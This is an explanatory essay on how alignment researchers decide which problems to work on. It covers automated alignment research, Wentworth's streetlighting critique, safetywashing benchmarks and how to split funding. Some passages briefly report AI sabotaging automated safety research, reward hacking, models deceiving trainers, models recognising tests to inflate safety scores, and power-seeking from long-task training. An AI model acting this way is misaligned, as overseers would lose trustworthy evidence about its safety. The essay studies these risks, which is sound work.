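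Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, were members of the project, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. A second test on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same weaknesses, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or one set of tools.

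The experts easily recognised that the papers were bad, which fits the Superalignment team's assumption that checking research is easier than doing it. The agents lacked a sense of which experiment would settle a question and when to abandon an approach. Using a benchmark provides some of that judgement, because its builders have already decided what counts as success.

### Why some research is harder to check

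The more dangerous case is research that looks good and is wrong. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a measurement improved. The two Anthropic studies belong here.
- Normal science has no single score, but experiments or proofs test its claims. He puts physics, mathematics and most empirical alignment research in this group, and the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set would fit it too.
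- In conceptual research, people have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing. His examples from alignment include the original report on eliciting latent knowledge, attempts to define agency, and overall arguments that a system is safe.

Carlsmith divides research by how people can check a result, not by how much insight it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he counts it as normal science because it made predictions that others could test. A topic can also change groups. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might deceive its trainers, but now they can run experiments on the question.

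Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is harder to check because people have a poor record of agreeing about it. Philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for centuries, while physicists have settled many disputes. If experts can't agree on which of two arguments is better, their ratings are a poor way to train or select an AI that writes such arguments. But he notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they reject its conclusions, so the ratings would still be of some use.

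Mistakes may also be more serious in alignment. A developer can usually try again when a new training method fails, but may not get the chance after accepting a flawed argument that a powerful system is safe.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Automated research could fail because the AI sabotages it, or because people and AI find no solution and recognize this. The researchers are more concerned about a third outcome, in which honest agents produce convincing work with errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice, and the developer becomes confident in a system that isn't safe. Repeated checking helps little if the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

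Their argument applies much less to the ten failures studied by Chen and colleagues, who used a benchmark rather than a reader's opinion to judge what worked. But deciding whether low scores for ten known failures mean that a model is safe to release still requires conceptual judgement.

### Whether automation widens the gap

These results suggest that AI will speed up the measurable parts of alignment first, while the conceptual parts lag. Wen and colleagues see an advantage in this. They argue that if agents take over well-specified problems, researchers can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement more.

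Both views can be right. A field might have 70 people working on measurable problems and 30 on conceptual ones, each producing one unit of progress a year. If agents make work on measurable problems ten times as productive and nobody changes jobs, measurable work grows from 70 units to 700 while conceptual work stays at 30. If 50 people move to conceptual problems, measurable work produces 200 units and conceptual work 80. Conceptual work has then more than doubled, even though the ratio of measurable to conceptual work has risen slightly, from 2.3 to 2.5.

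The example assumes that people who move are as good at conceptual work as those already doing it. This is doubtful, because someone excellent at running experiments may have no talent for defining a goal correctly. Employers and funders would also have to pay for the move. But agents increase the progress each dollar buys on measurable problems, so a funder who goes by measured returns might spend more on those problems.

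Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can work on without exploiting flaws in them. Many of the people agents replace may therefore end up building benchmarks. This work is partly conceptual, since somebody has to decide what a vague worry means before anyone can measure it. Building benchmarks does little to help with questions that nobody knows how to turn into a measurement.

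Carlsmith also thinks that agents that are good at experiments could test methods for supervising work that people can't easily check. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. A method that passed many such tests would deserve more trust on conceptual questions. He admits that the tests are harder to run in philosophy, where there are few agreed answers, and suggests starting with narrow questions on which experts agree.

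How much a wider gap matters depends mostly on how fast AI development goes, and that work also has many scores to improve. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capability, because the most serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. If each test takes that long, an agent can't test hundreds of remedies in a weekend. If conceptual work becomes twice as fast while AI development becomes ten times as fast, researchers will have less time to answer the conceptual questions than they would have had without automation.

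## The dispute over whether the field works on easy problems

AI agents will probably speed up measurable research first, and some critics think people already concentrate on it too much. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agents, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared questions and methods and then advance much faster, but he now thought most of them were "streetlighting". The term comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

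The essay assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. It explains how this could happen without anyone intending it.

### How visible output selects researchers

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results. He feels that he is making progress and funders can see his output, so he carries on. The effect of Bob's work on humanity's chances of survival is very hard to measure, so it has little influence on who stays.

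To see how strong the effect could be, suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, and each year funders renew 70% of those on the easy problem and 20% of those on the hard one. After three years, 0.7³ × 100, or about 34 people, are still working on the easy problem, and 0.2³ × 100, or about one, on the hard one. The result doesn't depend on how important either problem is, so it would be the same if the hard problem were a thousand times as important as the easy one.

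So the number of people working on a problem is poor evidence of how much it matters. The model doesn't prove more than that, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. If the 99 people who left the hard problem had no prospect of solving it, they were right to leave, as Wentworth says Alice was.

The model also leaves out newcomers. If another 100 people start on each problem every year, the totals just after each intake settle at about 333 on the easy problem and 125 on the hard one, so more than a quarter of the field is always working on the hard problem. But about 114 people on the easy problem have at least three years' experience, compared with one on the hard problem, so beginners on the hard problem would have almost nobody to teach them.

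Wentworth gives no data on renewal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The Alignment Research Center is an exception, because it has worked on eliciting latent knowledge and its successors since 2021 without solving the original problem. UK AISI is another, because it deliberately funds areas it thinks the community underrates.

Wentworth sees the same process inside AI companies. He describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another's views could just about be read as permitting it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views, and an even more convenient version of them spreads through the company. Even a reviewer who strongly disliked the essay agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

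### Turning away from problems with no first step

Selection can't be the whole explanation, in Wentworth's view, because newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, starts on eliciting latent knowledge and notices the problem of fooled sensors. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on accurate sensors at all. She can't see even a first step, so within seconds she goes back to something easier. Her reasons come later:

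- She adds an assumption that simplifies the problem, and claims that it is impossible otherwise.
- She hopes that solving an easier version will be useful progress.
- She aims only to help with near-term AI, and hopes that those systems will solve the harder problems.
- Most often, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

A researcher who had thought carefully and chosen well would also give the first three reasons. Wentworth expects anyone argued out of one excuse to soon find another, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against his view. Hamming advised scientists to put little work into problems they can't yet attack, and Carol goes against that advice only if she also stops looking for a way to attack them.

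Readers reported conflicting experiences of the field. One doubted that people behave like Carol, since the field rewards anyone who points out an important new difficulty. Another replied that five years earlier researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety and thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. A fourth estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. Each may have accurately described the researchers they knew.

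Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. He blames effective altruism student clubs, which in his view mostly bring in ordinary science undergraduates. He thinks people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc often see a way to start on the hard problems, because they know a lot of applied mathematics and can borrow tools that worked on similar problems. One critical reviewer replied that the essay misdescribes the technical background of MATS trainees.

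If Wentworth is right about physicists, tractability depends partly on who would do the work. A problem that one group has no plan for attacking might be fairly tractable for another, and a survey of the first group wouldn't show this. But technical knowledge may not be what is missing. Another reader thought the rarer quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before one of his main results. That would make it hard for funders to choose whom to support, because someone who will eventually succeed may have no more to show after five years than someone who never will.

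### Soares's test of research plans

One of the essays Wentworth refers his readers to is by Nate Soares of MIRI. In 2022 Soares went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each, if it succeeded on its own terms, would solve what he considers the hard part of alignment. He calls the hard part the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on but its alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children but did not stop them from inventing birth control once they were clever enough.

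On eliciting latent knowledge, Soares asks what happens to the reporter when the AI suddenly develops new concepts. He compares the reporter to someone who has tracked the brains of mammals through evolution and understands their vision well, but then has to interpret a descendant that is thinking about abstract mathematics. To keep up, the reporter would have to be very capable, and someone would have to make sure it stayed honest.

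Soares concluded that most plans either assume the hard part away or try to avoid it. He thought the problem was of ordinary difficulty but that hardly anyone was working on it, and predicted "death by problem not assailed". He made an exception for interpretability, though he thought its researchers were not ambitious enough. He also praised Wentworth's research into whether different minds arrive at the same concepts. He did not expect it to work, but thought success would solve a large part of the problem. He estimated that the theoretical work MIRI supported would take a century to produce enough understanding at the previous decade's rate of progress, unless early breakthroughs led to others or fifty people worked on it instead of three to six.

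Soares's test separates two judgements that the 2025 survey's promise score multiplies together. This is useful because a plan can be very likely to succeed and still leave the main danger untouched. But his verdicts depend on the sharp left turn happening, and he says his view doesn't predict much more evidence before it does. A researcher who expects gradual change therefore has no reason to accept his ranking, and studying the next generation of models may not settle who is right. He also wrote most of the opposing arguments himself, as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them.

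### Language models as a precedent for indirect progress

Leo Gao replied to Wentworth that progress on a hard problem often does not look like a direct attack on it. For example, some language specialists for years dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that never reached real meaning. They had some grounds, since even fairly recent networks struggled with simple reasoning. But the networks kept improving, and research that addressed meaning more directly did no better. Gao also estimates that at least 90% of papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building general AI, even though the field is advancing alarmingly fast.

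Wentworth answered that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, because other researchers imitate popular work. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and when the paper on how language models improve with scale came out, almost nobody noticed it.

The precedent is good evidence that a field can produce a large amount of useless work without being stuck, but weaker evidence that current alignment research will succeed. Researchers who believed in larger language models could train one and see whether it wrote better, whereas the corresponding test of alignment may require a system far more capable than people, and a failure might be irreversible. Gao also chose an example that worked, and many other approaches in AI once looked promising but led nowhere. His claim about interpretability is modest, since he compares it to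 GPT-2 at a time when nobody could tell whether GPT-2 was a first step towards general AI or a curiosity.

Wentworth and Gao disagree less about interpretability than their general positions suggest. Wentworth thinks about 90% of it is poor, but that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had ten times as much time as it seems to have. Gao then named four other areas he considers promising: deliberately creating small examples of alignment failures, studying why networks generalise as they do, building reward models that stay accurate under heavy optimisation, and scalable oversight. Wentworth considers all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, except for one mathematical branch of generalisation research.

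As one test, he asks whether a result will still matter after other people have solved the rest of the problem and changed many things in unpredictable ways. The guarantee from randomised smoothing does well on this test because it holds for any classifier. So does the original theorem about debate, which holds however the debaters are built. The directions that Anthropic's researchers subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations do badly because they belong to one model. But the procedure for finding such directions may work on the next model, so the judgement depends on whether the directions or the procedure count as the result.

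A theorem can also survive every change because it is irrelevant to any system anyone will build, so the criterion can at most rule work out. It may rule out too much, because a method that works for only two years could be enough if the models it keeps safe can help align their successors. Wentworth lists this hope among Carol's excuses. Whether it is an excuse depends on how well those models can do research that has no score, which Claude Opus 4.8 did badly in 2026.

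### When the easier problem is the right choice

In a later review of 2024 posts on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader scored the post at −4. The reviewer repeated an objection from the year before, that "much of what [Wentworth] calls streetlighting is actually correct prioritization by tractability", but accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem.

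In principle this is right, since a funder who ignored tractability would fund research on teleportation. But the standard framework also counts the people already working on a problem. Suppose 34 researchers work on the easy problem and one works on the hard problem, which is ten times less tractable. With logarithmic returns, an extra person would do more good on the hard problem unless the easy one were at least 3.4 times as important. If the hard problem were a hundred times less tractable, the full width of Kwa's range, it would have to be about three times as important as the easy one for the extra person to do more good there. These figures are rough, because the logarithmic rule is least reliable for a field of one person, but they show that low tractability alone can't justify a very lopsided field.

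The framework multiplies tractability by importance, so work of no importance scores zero no matter how tractable it is. Wentworth believes that most of the popular research contributes nothing to aligning AI much smarter than people. Anyone who accepts that should abandon the research even if it is advancing quickly, so the reviewer must also argue that the research matters.

Some theorists took a position in between. One thought empirical research was valuable, but that an additional person would achieve more in theory because it was much more neglected. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth had held up as a model, called Wentworth's blanket dismissals silly and described safety by debate as vitally important. The organiser believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but may well come too late or fail.

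The order in which a researcher works on the parts of a problem also matters. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* considers a project whose parts all have to succeed. Suppose part A takes two years and is sure to work, while part C takes two years and has a 10% chance. Starting with C instead of A doesn't change the chance of finishing the project, but it cuts the average time spent from four years to 2.2, because nine times out of ten the researcher can stop after C fails. The essay warns particularly about starting with an easy part that has fast feedback, because it gives a constant feeling of progress. It accepts starting with A if that would help with C or show how tractable C is.

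A critic of the essay replied that the advice applies only if the whole problem is solvable, most of the value depends on the hardest part, and nobody can easily check whether the approaches to the easier parts work. The critic thought this combination was rare. In alignment, people disagree mainly about the second condition. If safeguards for moderately capable systems would prevent a lot of harm on their own, work on them isn't wasted even if the theory of superintelligence fails.

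Gavenčiak (2025), in *Sample Interesting First*, suggests that researchers can reduce the pull of easy projects by first coming up with ideas that would serve an ambitious goal and only then discarding the intractable ones. The order matters because nobody has a complete list of possible projects, and a person who starts with tractability will mostly think of variations on things they already know how to do.

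### Whether better safety scores mean better safety research

Bob's defenders can point to rising scores on safety benchmarks, but some of those scores would have risen without him. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of many language models a single capability score based on standard tests of ability, then calculated how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety gave the same order as ranking them by capability.

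The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores on tests of social bias followed capability much less closely. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were generally less safe because they knew more. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure followed capability closely and another hardly did.

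Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, which extends the earlier advice in *Pragmatic AI Safety* to discount gains that better models bring anyway. A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities can still be useful, since a truthful model is useful whatever made it truthful. But a funder learns more about tractability from a benchmark with a low correlation, because improvements on it are more likely to come from safety work.

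Reinforcement learning seems to have made some safety problems worse since then, including reward hacking. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, which could inflate their safety scores. The correlations from 2024 can't show how large this inflation is, because they compare test scores with each other and not with behaviour in real use.

### How hard people expect alignment to be

People who accept the same measurements can still weight them very differently, because they disagree about how hard alignment will turn out to be. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic described three broad scenarios:

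- **Optimistic.** Existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse and social disruption, so more alignment research adds little.
- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic.** Nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. The most useful research would demonstrate this convincingly enough to stop developers from building one.

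Measured progress deserves the most weight in the intermediate scenario, where better tests and training methods gradually reduce the danger. In the pessimistic scenario, the same progress could do harm by making developers confident in methods that will fail. Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good results on today's models are only weak evidence about which scenario is real. In 2024 MIRI withdrew from research to advocate a halt to AI development, which makes sense for an institute that thinks the truth is probably near the pessimistic end.

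Two researchers at Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from much of the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He expects the hardest problems to arise when people must supervise systems smarter than themselves, and when developers train models on long real-world tasks, which may reward seeking power. Jan Leike argued in January 2026 that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. He was encouraged by how much better recent models did in alignment audits, and he still favours the plan from his time at OpenAI to automate alignment research.

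Leike and Hubinger both think that current models behave fairly well and that alignment is unsolved. They disagree about how much can be inferred from that behaviour about systems that people can't supervise. Leike's evidence is easier to check, but it comes largely from the kind of test that models increasingly recognise. Hubinger is concerned about conditions that current experiments only partly reproduce, so improving audit scores can't do much to address his concern.

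Christiano's position lies between the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. He thinks existing methods will more likely than not keep working until AI is broadly superhuman, but he works on a replacement for them.

### Dividing effort when nobody knows the difficulty

The obvious response to this uncertainty is a portfolio of approaches, and the best argument for one is that different approaches can fail for different reasons. Soares wrote that he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas, even if he doubted each of them. If each agenda independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If all of them relied on one assumption that had a 2% chance of being true, that chance would be 2%. By this reasoning, a hundred teams testing small variations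 on human feedback are a much worse portfolio than a hundred teams pursuing unrelated approaches.

Diminishing returns also favour spreading the effort. Imagine a funder with 100 researchers who thinks there is a 70% chance that extending current methods will be enough and a 30% chance that alignment needs new theory. If only the relevant kind of work helps in each case, and each doubling of the researchers brings the same benefit, the funder should choose the number x on current methods that makes this as large as possible:

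0.7 ln(x) + 0.3 ln(100 − x)

The answer is 70, so the best split matches the probabilities. A funder who gives current methods a 95% chance should put 95 people on them, and one who gives them a 20% chance should put 20. Under a portfolio approach, both funders spread their effort, but they still disagree widely about how much each side should get.

The split also depends on tractability. Suppose the field now has 95 people working on current methods and five on theory, and the funder accepts the 70% and 30% estimates. If the two areas are equally tractable, the next researcher would do about eight times as much good working on theory as on current methods. But if theory is a tenth as tractable, so that doubling the number of theorists brings only a tenth of the benefit, the next researcher would do about a fifth less good there. A tenfold difference in tractability is well within the range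 that informed people argue about, and here it would reverse the decision.

Somebody therefore has to set the shares of funding using estimates that no experiment can currently settle. Otherwise, grant renewals will determine the shares, and renewals favour whatever produced visible results last year. A funder could counter this by reserving a fixed share of its money for long grants on problems that nobody yet knows how to start on. It would then have to choose recipients without results to judge them by, much as Open Philanthropy did when it assessed MIRI in 2016.
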